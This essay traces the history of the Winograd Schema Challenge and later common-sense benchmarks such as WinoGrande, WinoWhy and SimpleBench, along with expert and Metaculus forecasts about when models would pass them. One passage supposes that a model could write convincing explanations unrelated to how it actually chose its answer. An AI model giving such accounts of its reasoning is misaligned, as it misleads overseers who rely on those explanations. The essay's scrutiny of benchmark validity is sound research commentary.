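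The strength of this evidence depends on how often a program without common sense would score as high. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of programs with common sense would pass. If only 1 percent of programs without it would pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a program has common sense by 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. If half of them would pass, it multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Much of the dispute is about how easily a program could pass without common sense. Fine-tuning on thousands of similar sentences makes passing without it easier, so GPT-3's score is better evidence of common sense than the slightly higher score of RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande.

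Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers often understate what the best systems can do, in many cases by citing the failures of older ones. From one 2021 conference, he randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. Anyone who surveys this literature may therefore compare the strengths of new models with the weaknesses of old ones. On SuperGLUE's Winograd task, for example, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96 percent.

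The format of the questions may explain some of that difference, since it had a large effect on RoBERTa's score on the same task. Bowman gives a clearer example from reading comprehension. In 2017 Jia and Liang altered the passages in a test called SQuAD in ways that fooled programs but not people. The best system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version. XLNet, released two years later, scored 69, with about half as many errors. In 2020 researchers were still citing the 2017 result as true of current systems.

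Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He proposes no similar rule for successes, because researchers usually check that a new generation of models can repeat them. He doesn't claim that models have humanlike understanding, and he accepts that hype is a problem. He also grants that it is rational to be suspicious of new impressive scores, because so many earlier ones have led to disappointment.

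### What understanding would add

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes an evenly split field. In a survey of 480 language researchers that year, 51 percent thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power.

Some people on both sides were very sure. Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote that systems like Google's LaMDA "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts", and later accused doubters of "AI denialism". Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun thought that systems trained on language alone were "doomed to a shallow understanding".

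Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had made a stronger claim in 2020. They argued that language models learn only from form, the words themselves, so this training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Bowman accepts the argument if "meaning" is a relation between language and the world outside it. But he points out that, by this definition, a translation program that built a rich internal model of the world from text alone, and used it to interpret every sentence, would still have no access to meaning. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how well a program will do on tasks that take place in text, such as resolving pronouns.

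Mitchell and Krakauer link humanlike understanding to concepts, which they describe as compact mental models of how things cause one another. Concepts let people make reliable predictions in new situations, reason about what would have happened otherwise, and explain their thinking. They wrote that the models of 2022 had shown only "limited sparks" of these abilities. They also warned that tests made for people may not suit machines that can store so many correlations. Such a machine might find patterns in any test that are too subtle for people to notice, and use them to get a nearly perfect score without humanlike understanding.

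It is reasonable to warn that a model may have passed a particular test by using spurious correlations. Researchers can look for those patterns and remove them, as Niven and Kao did with BERT and the argument questions. But if sceptics explain every high score this way, nobody can test their claim that models don't understand. Mitchell and Krakauer recognise this problem. They ask whether it would still make sense to call the correlations "spurious" if they produced abilities equivalent to human understanding, and suggest that this might be a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

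Some people who rejected the Winograd result had questioned whether correct answers were enough before any program passed the test. Ortiz asked for explanations in 2013, and Douglas Hofstadter had warned in 2011 that clever tricks might be enough to pass. The test's designers, however, changed their minds. In 2012 they thought that a program answering a series of schemas correctly was very probably thinking, but ten years later Davis and Morgenstern called the same performance weak and unconvincing evidence of common sense. Changing one's mind after a surprise is reasonable, as long as a machine could meet the new standard.

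### Can a model pick the right explanation?

Zhang and colleagues turned the reasons they had collected into a test of explanations. A model gets a schema question with its correct answer and must judge whether a proposed reason for that answer is good. One question reads "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry", where "it" refers to the fish. A good reason is that hungry things tend to eat. A bad reason is that the worm is the one being eaten, which someone had written for the other version of the question, where "it" was tasty instead of hungry.

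Each question started with fifteen reasons. Five came from people explaining the correct answer, five from people explaining the opposite answer to the paired question, and five from GPT-2. Five workers then voted on each reason. The finished test contains 1,270 reasons that at least four workers accepted and 1,595 that at most one accepted, so a program that rejected everything would score 56 percent. Zhang and colleagues report that models with about 90 percent accuracy on the schemas still had difficulty judging the reasons. Models trained on the reasons did better, but their performance depended on how similar the test data were to the training data.

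Two other collections of explanations, WinoLogic and E-WinoGrande, appeared in 2021. WinoLogic derives each answer in formal logic and then puts the derivation into ordinary English, so that a correct explanation would contain every necessary step. E-WinoGrande has a small set of explanations for WinoGrande sentences. Kocijan and colleagues wrote in their review that models able to answer schemas still seemed unable to identify the right explanations in these collections.

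These results count against the models of the time, but some of WinoWhy's questions are less clear than they look. For example, the statement that the worm is the one being eaten is true, and it is half of a good explanation because it tells the reader which animal is eating. People also disagreed about the reasons, and the test left out 1,230 of the 4,095 (30 percent), apparently because the workers had split three to two. If so, the average agreement between two workers could not have been above 82 percent, which doesn't fit the 91.5 percent reported in the paper.

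The experiments used BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, all from 2018 or 2019, so they don't show that models of 2025 and 2026 would fail. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and GPT-4 got more schema pairs right when it did so. But a model might learn to write convincing explanations that have little to do with how it chose its answer. Passing WinoWhy would therefore show that a model can recognise good reasons, but not that it used them to answer.

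Researchers can also ask what a correct answer shows about a person's understanding. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 25 language models on everyday two-option questions and attributes the reasoning of both to shared pattern-matching mechanisms. In one part of the study, 49 people looked again at each question they had got wrong and then wrote down why they had chosen their answer. This helps separate guesses from mistakes that a person makes consistently and can defend. If people do rely on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, finding that a model does too is not enough to show that it lacks common sense.

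### Everyday questions since 2024

Newer tests give more direct evidence about current models. In September 2024, Philip L presented one, SimpleBench, in *No, LLMs still can’t reason like humans. This simple test reveals why*. In a sample question, Stephen puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, spins the plate upside down several times to inspect the other side, and then counts the vegetables still on top. The answer is zero, because everything has fallen off. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually answered one or two, perhaps because the question also includes an instruction not to count fruit.

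The SimpleBench test has 213 questions with six options each, according to a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The score is the average of five runs, and guessing would score about 17 percent.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2025 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2026 | 79.6% |
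| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 83.6% |
| People | – | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 86.6% |

The scores for 2024 and 2025 models come from a November 2025 copy of SimpleBench's own website, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. Mikhail Doroshenko reported in a newsletter that Claude Fable overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro in June 2026. The scores for Fable 5.1 and both versions of Astra are less certain because they come from a browser company's summary of the leaderboard as of September 8, Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), and Tabbit warns that it could not recheck the original.

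The human score is the average of nine people who answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers, its standard error is about 2.5 points, even if we treat every answer as independent. The top models' lead of almost three points could easily be chance, so we can't conclude from these figures that models have overtaken people. But if the September scores are right, the large gap of 2024 has closed.

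That gap arose partly because Philip L chose test questions that exposed particular weaknesses in the models of the time. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7 percent, worse than guessing, which suggests that the wrong options misled it. The later successes are harder to dismiss. Philip L kept most of the questions private, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, although developers may have trained their models on similar trick questions. The standard prompt also helps somewhat by telling the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer".

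The conclusion on SimpleBench's website would be true of any score below 100 percent, including the human one. When the best score was o1-preview's 41.7 percent, the site's introduction said that memorised knowledge and approximate reasoning were "not always enough to answer basic questions just yet". The version online in November 2026 gives the top score as 81.9 percent and repeats the sentence word for word.

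An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that when developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, this "just means getting better at the specific test". That is a good reason to distrust any single leaderboard, but the claim is too strong as a general rule, because training RoBERTa on WinoGrande also improved its results on COPA.

Kocijan and colleagues had suggested using larger, less structured tasks, even if they were harder to mark, and other recent tests come closer to this. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a test built from everyday tasks such as meal planning and apartment hunting. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, about 100 users wrote tasks, and users also helped to write the marking criteria. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 49.3 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 80 percent. OpenAI was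 testing its own models, and without a human score it is hard to say how good 80 percent is.

Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, from the same month, describes a reliability test of 544 elementary text and image questions. It checks whether a model gets a task right every time, including when the wording or details change slightly. In one question, the model must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google reports that leading models improved significantly over the previous six months, but the announcement gives no human baseline.

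### What would count against each side

Kocijan and colleagues want to see a system read a long document and answer open questions about it in its own words, or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. They also suggest that an examiner could ask follow-up questions to probe its understanding. If a model did these things as reliably as people, across the subjects missing from the schemas, their argument from narrow coverage and unreliability would mostly no longer apply. The abilities on Mitchell and Krakauer's list would be similar evidence, unless sceptics attributed every success to hidden correlations. No result from a text-only model would count against Bender and Koller's claim, because it follows from their definition of "meaning".

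*Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework for judging a system by its answers and explanations. Researchers can vary the questions and what counts as a good response, so the two sides could agree on a standard before seeing the scores, even if they still disagreed about what understanding is.

People who treat high scores as evidence of usable knowledge should change their minds if one of the strongest current models often fails ordinary questions that were not chosen to trick it. It would also count against their view if scores fell to chance once researchers removed the cues, or if a model solved the trophy schema but could not use the same facts about size to plan how to pack a suitcase.

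Google's exam could provide some of this evidence, because it uses everyday questions and tests for inconsistent answers. But Google has also invited the public to submit questions that current models get wrong. A low score on those would show that such questions exist, but not how often a model fails in ordinary use.

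## What forecasters expected and what happened

Few dated forecasts about Winograd schemas survive. One comes from a panel of AI researchers, probably in January 2017, and several come from Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' predictions. The people who warned early on that programs would pass the test without understanding language did not say when.

### A forecast from a conference panel

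In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) recalls a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can) was very far off. From the audience, he asked the panelists to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody would manage in the next two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas. A recent result had been between 50 and 60 percent, and this panelist was "quite confident" that no technique would reach 80 or 90 percent within two years.

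Yudkowsky's details fit one event well, though he does not name the conference or the speaker. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was present. Yudkowsky also mentions a paper that reported a 70 percent result, and says it was submitted at most 44 days after the conference. IJCAI, the conference that had hosted the Winograd competition the year before, accepted papers until February 20, 2017, which is 44 days after January 7.

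*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the schedule of a meeting at Asilomar, California, which Yudkowsky attended. On the morning of January 7, Hassabis discussed human-level AI with Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Oren Etzioni, Anca Dragan, Guru Banavar and Tom Gruber. A panel on the same subject had met three days earlier, but it had only four speakers, which doesn't fit Yudkowsky's account that most of the panel agreed and two stayed quiet. The date is therefore fairly certain, but the speaker could be almost any of the eight. The schedule links to a video of the panel, which might identify the speaker if it includes the questions.

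When a two-year forecast from January 2017 expired in January 2019, the best score on all of WSC273 was Trinh and Le's 63.7 percent, so the forecast was right. GPT-2 scored 70.7 percent a month later, and the first scores above 80 percent came in November 2019. Programs had reached 89 percent on WNLI by July of that year, but scores on the two sets are not comparable.

### The 70 percent paper

Yudkowsky published his essay in October 2017, when the forecast had 15 months left. He wrote that a big breakthrough had come within a few months of the panel, and that the forecaster might be feeling nervous. Someone had found him the 70 percent paper as an example, though he didn't think it was the breakthrough he remembered. That paper is very probably *Cause-Effect Knowledge Acquisition and Neural Association Model*, which Quan Liu, Jiang and colleagues presented at IJCAI that year.

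That score is weak evidence about the forecast. The team hand-picked 70 problems from the published collection that depended on cause and effect, and labelled the key events themselves. For "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak", they gave the program "weak", "not lift" and "not be lifted". The program only had to determine whether being weak goes better with not lifting or with not being lifted.

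The program got 49 of the 70 right, or 70 percent. It was the best of eight versions, which differed in design and number of layers and averaged 64 percent. If it had guessed on the other 203 sentences of WSC273, its expected score on the whole set would have been about 55 percent, so the paper gave the forecaster no reason to worry.

### Was the confidence reasonable?

A forecast can come true and still express too much or too little confidence. Suppose "quite confident" meant 90 percent, and that the chance of a breakthrough was the same in every month until one came. The speaker would then have given this probability to a breakthrough by November 2019, 34 months after the panel:

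1 − 0.9^(34/24) = 0.14

By that reading, the result was a mild surprise. If the phrase meant 98 percent, the probability is 3 percent and the result was a much bigger surprise. Both probabilities are probably too low, since a forecaster who expects methods to improve would give later months a higher chance.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his reply to the essay that people use "very confident" for anything from less than 90 percent to more than 99, so a careful speaker would have to guess how the audience would interpret it. He agreed with Yudkowsky that there will be no clear public signal before general AI arrives, but thought Yudkowsky had treated the panel unfairly.

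Yudkowsky took the silence and the hesitant answers as a sign that the researchers had no real model of future progress to support their talk of decades. Mowshowitz thought silence was to be expected from people who had stopped to think, because naming the least impressive impossible thing requires searching through many candidates and estimating a probability for each. A good answer also gains the speaker very little. People would have called the forecaster lucky if the best score had reached 78 percent, and laughed if it had reached 80. Mowshowitz found the two answers "honest, reasonable and interesting".

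The outcome supports Mowshowitz about this answer. The speaker gave a threshold and a deadline, covered every possible technique, and was right.

It doesn't settle Yudkowsky's larger complaint, that people who expect decades of slow progress judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have. He had asked on Twitter how long it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five years. The history of the schemas fits his argument. The transformer, the type of network behind BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, first appeared in June 2017, five months after the panel. The forecast covered two years and held despite the change of tools, but it would have failed over three.

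Forecasters had better evidence by February 2019. A straight line through Trinh and Le's score and GPT-2's, eight months apart, reaches 90 percent in about December 2020. Two points make a poor trend, but the projected date was only about a year too late. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) is another history that omits both scores, which makes the result look harder to foresee than it was.

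### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus users answered two questions about the Winograd competition and two about SuperGLUE, which includes a version of the challenge.

| Question | Open for forecasts | Forecasters | Final forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant progress in the 2018 Winograd competition? | December 2016 to February 2018 | 72 | 33% | Ambiguous |
| Best score in the 2019/2020 competition? | June 2018 to May 2020 | 77 | 88.7 | Ambiguous |
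| One model averaging 90% on SuperGLUE by May 2020? | August to December 2019 | 74 | 85% | No |
| When will a model match people on SuperGLUE? | – | 37 | March 11, 2021 | December 30, 2020 |

Metaculus opened its question *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016) about three weeks before the Asilomar panel. Forecasters gave a one-in-three chance of "significant progress", which is compatible with the panel member's view, since a program could make significant progress without reaching 80 percent. The organisers never held the 2018 competition, which the Wikipedia article *Winograd Schema Challenge* describes as cancelled. That is probably why Metaculus could not resolve the question either way.

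Three days after that question closed as ambiguous, a user called Anthony (2018) opened its successor, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge*. The median forecast was 88.7 percent, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 81.7 to 93.0. The final median may largely reflect an already published score rather than foresight. The record was 63.7 percent in June 2018, but the question stayed open until May 1, 2020, almost six months after RoBERTa's 90.1 percent on WSC273, and Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts.

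The median forecast was below the published record, which is a little odd. Some users may not have returned to update their forecasts, and others may have expected a program to do worse on Davis's 60 unpublished schemas. No competition took place, so nobody can say how accurate the forecast was.

In Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019), forecasters gave an 85 percent chance that one model would average at least 90 percent on SuperGLUE by early May 2020, but none did. The question had opened two weeks after the RoBERTa paper appeared, and forecasters may have expected scores to keep rising at the same pace.

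The score that Metaculus gave this forecast also shows that the optimism wasn't only a late development. For a yes-or-no question, the site calculates

100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability given to what actually happened, and averages this over the time the question was open. The community's score was −125.7. A forecaster who gave "no" a steady 21 percent, and therefore "yes" 79 percent, would have earned the same.

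Forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline on SuperGLUE?* made a smaller error in the other direction. Their median was March 11, 2021, and a model matched the human score ten weeks earlier, just inside the middle half of their forecasts, which began on December 26, 2020. The human average on SuperGLUE is almost exactly 90 percent, so the two questions were about nearly the same event. Since one group expected it about eight months or more too soon and the other slightly too late, these forecasts don't show a general habit of underestimating language models.

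### Early warnings

Kocijan and colleagues collected warnings that other researchers had given the test's designers. The most detailed came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote to Davis on February 5, 2011. He liked Winograd's sentence but considered it one type of example among thousands, and thought it misleading to treat it as the crux of language understanding. He thought a prize would not persuade anyone to take on the general problem, because people rightly found it daunting. Instead, it would attract "very smart engineering types" looking for tricks that worked on this one kind of sentence. He feared the challenge would do more harm than good by drawing effort away from the larger question.

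Hovy made his prediction about a smart graduate student in 2011. Craig Boutilier responded to the proposal at a 2012 conference, after Morgenstern had presented it. He said that researchers tend to solve challenges sooner or later, and asked the designers whether solving this one would be enough to convince them that a program was intelligent. At a 2015 workshop, Dan Weld argued that people would learn to game any narrow test without making real progress in the field.

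A forecaster can be right about when programs will pass a test but wrong about how they will pass it or what passing will mean. The table lists these parts of each prediction separately.

| Forecaster | When | How | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter, 2011 | No date | Tricks for one kind of sentence | No understanding |
| Hovy, 2011 | No date | A smart graduate student with the right resources | – |
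| Levesque and colleagues, 2012 | No date | Stored knowledge and reasoning | Very probably thinking |
| Boutilier, 2012 | Sooner or later | – | Asked whether it would be convincing |
| Weld, 2015 | No date | Gaming a narrow test | No real progress |
| Panel member, 2017 | Not within two years | Any technique | – |

The designers made no dated forecast that could be proved wrong. Davis (2013) wrote that automated vision and language understanding were far below human abilities, and inferred that computers with superhuman general intelligence were not imminent. That was a fair description of 2013, but "not imminent" gives no date. Ortiz was more specific. He expected no one to pass the competition planned for February 2018, and no program of the time was close to 90 percent.

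Journalists also judged the state of the field correctly. Quartz's *easy questions that computers are terrible at answering*, published the month after the 2016 competition, noted that Google and Baidu had not entered but called it unlikely that even Google had closed the gap with people. Two years later, Trinh and Le at Google had reached only 63.7 percent.

### The mistake about method

The designers were most clearly wrong about how a program would pass. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wrote in their abstract that statistical techniques applied to large bodies of text could not easily find the answers. That wording didn't rule out statistical success, but they expected programs to pass by reasoning over stored facts, and the programs that passed had learned by predicting words.

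Hofstadter and Weld were closer, but not entirely right. They expected engineers to build something for this particular test. The fine-tuned programs of 2019 fit that description, but GPT-3, which scored almost as well without fine-tuning, does not. Hofstadter also assumed that nobody attracted by a prize would work on the broader problem. A broad method that nobody had developed for the prize solved the schemas along with many other tasks.

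Kocijan and colleagues write that Hofstadter, Boutilier, Hovy, Weld and Ortiz "all turned out to be correct". They were correct on the point they agreed on, that a program could pass without convincing the test's designers that it had common sense. But this assessment gives them too much credit for predicting the method, and whether the later models understood nothing at all is still disputed.

### The mistake about what passing would mean

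The designers could have answered Boutilier's question in 2012 without a forecast, by deciding what a score of 90 percent would convince them of and whether it would matter how the program achieved it. Instead, Davis and Morgenstern changed their minds after programs had passed.

Yudkowsky gives a general reason to expect this kind of disappointment. People are unsure how much intelligence each task requires. If a hundred tasks look equally hard, some will be much easier than the others, and machines will usually do those first. An early success is therefore evidence of progress in AI, but also evidence that people had overestimated how much intelligence the task required. For example, he argues that when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, we learned mostly that a computer could play chess well without techniques that generalise.

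*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* argues that weaknesses in the Winograd Schema Challenge let programs pass without human-level intelligence, as had happened with the Turing test. If those weaknesses were the main reason programs passed, similar tests without them should have taken much longer to beat. Comparing when programs beat each test gives a rough idea of how much the weaknesses mattered.

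### How much time the flaws saved

The table shows when models passed 80 and 90 percent on the original test and on versions that remove some of its flaws.

| Test | Above 80% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| WSC273 | November 2019 | November 2019 |
| WSC273 without the associative items | November 2019 | – |
| WSC273 without questions that overlap GPT-3's training text | May 2020 | – |
| WinoGrande | 2020 | 2021 |

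Removing the associative items hardly changes the date, because RoBERTa still scores above 88 percent. GPT-3 still scores about 86 percent without the overlapping questions. If a panel member had chosen 80 percent on either cleaned-up version, the forecast would have failed within about the same year.

WinoGrande is a better check because its sentences are new and its makers filtered them to remove cues. Models passed 90 percent on it in 2021, 14 to 25 months after they did on WSC273. Counting from January 2017, models took 34 months to pass 90 percent on WSC273 and four to five years on WinoGrande. By this measure, the flaws in WSC273 brought the date forward by one or two years. A forecast that the schemas would last for decades would have been wrong for both tests.

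This estimate could be off in either direction. WinoGrande's makers used RoBERTa to choose which questions to keep, so the test was especially hard for similar models and may have lasted longer than a neutral test would have. But they also published 40,000 training questions, which made high scores easier to reach, whereas WSC273 had no training set. WinoGrande also has flaws, such as sentences that can be answered by word association, so models may have reached some of their scores too soon.

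By stricter measures, models took longer to match people. In Yamakoshi and colleagues' 2023 experiment, GPT-4 was still five points behind people on single sentences, more than three years after the record on WSC273. Part of that delay is due to a harder test, because GPT-4 was given no worked examples, while the models that passed 90 percent on WinoGrande had trained on its questions.

The flaws mattered far more on the argument test that Niven and Kao examined than on the Winograd test. Removing the cues reduced BERT's score from 77 percent to chance. At one point, 68 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of September 16, 2026 for when AI will outperform people on argument reasoning, seven years after BERT had seemed to be within three points of people.

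### Which forecasts people remember

The forecasts in this history are not a fair sample. Yudkowsky told the panel story to criticise the researchers' silence and hesitation, and he might never have mentioned a panel that answered readily. His historical examples raise a similar concern. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one three years later. People remember these predictions because they were so badly wrong. The history leaves out anyone who said in 1901 that safe or cheap flight was fifty years away.

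The warnings about the test have been similarly selected, but in favor of those that proved right. Kocijan and colleagues call Hofstadter's email "prescient" and quote it at length in a paper about how the test fell short. If a colleague had written to Davis in 2011 that no program would pass without real understanding, the paper would have been less likely to mention it. If twenty people had commented on the proposal and a quarter of them had been right by luck, a list of those who were right would also contain five names.

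Metaculus recorded its forecasts before the outcomes, which avoids most of this problem. But only two of the four questions have clear answers, and both concern an average over many tasks rather than schemas alone.

Surveys also avoid picking forecasts with hindsight, but the answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two machine learning conferences in 2015. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50 percent chance of this within 44 years, while those asked when machines could do every occupation gave a 50 percent chance within 121 years.
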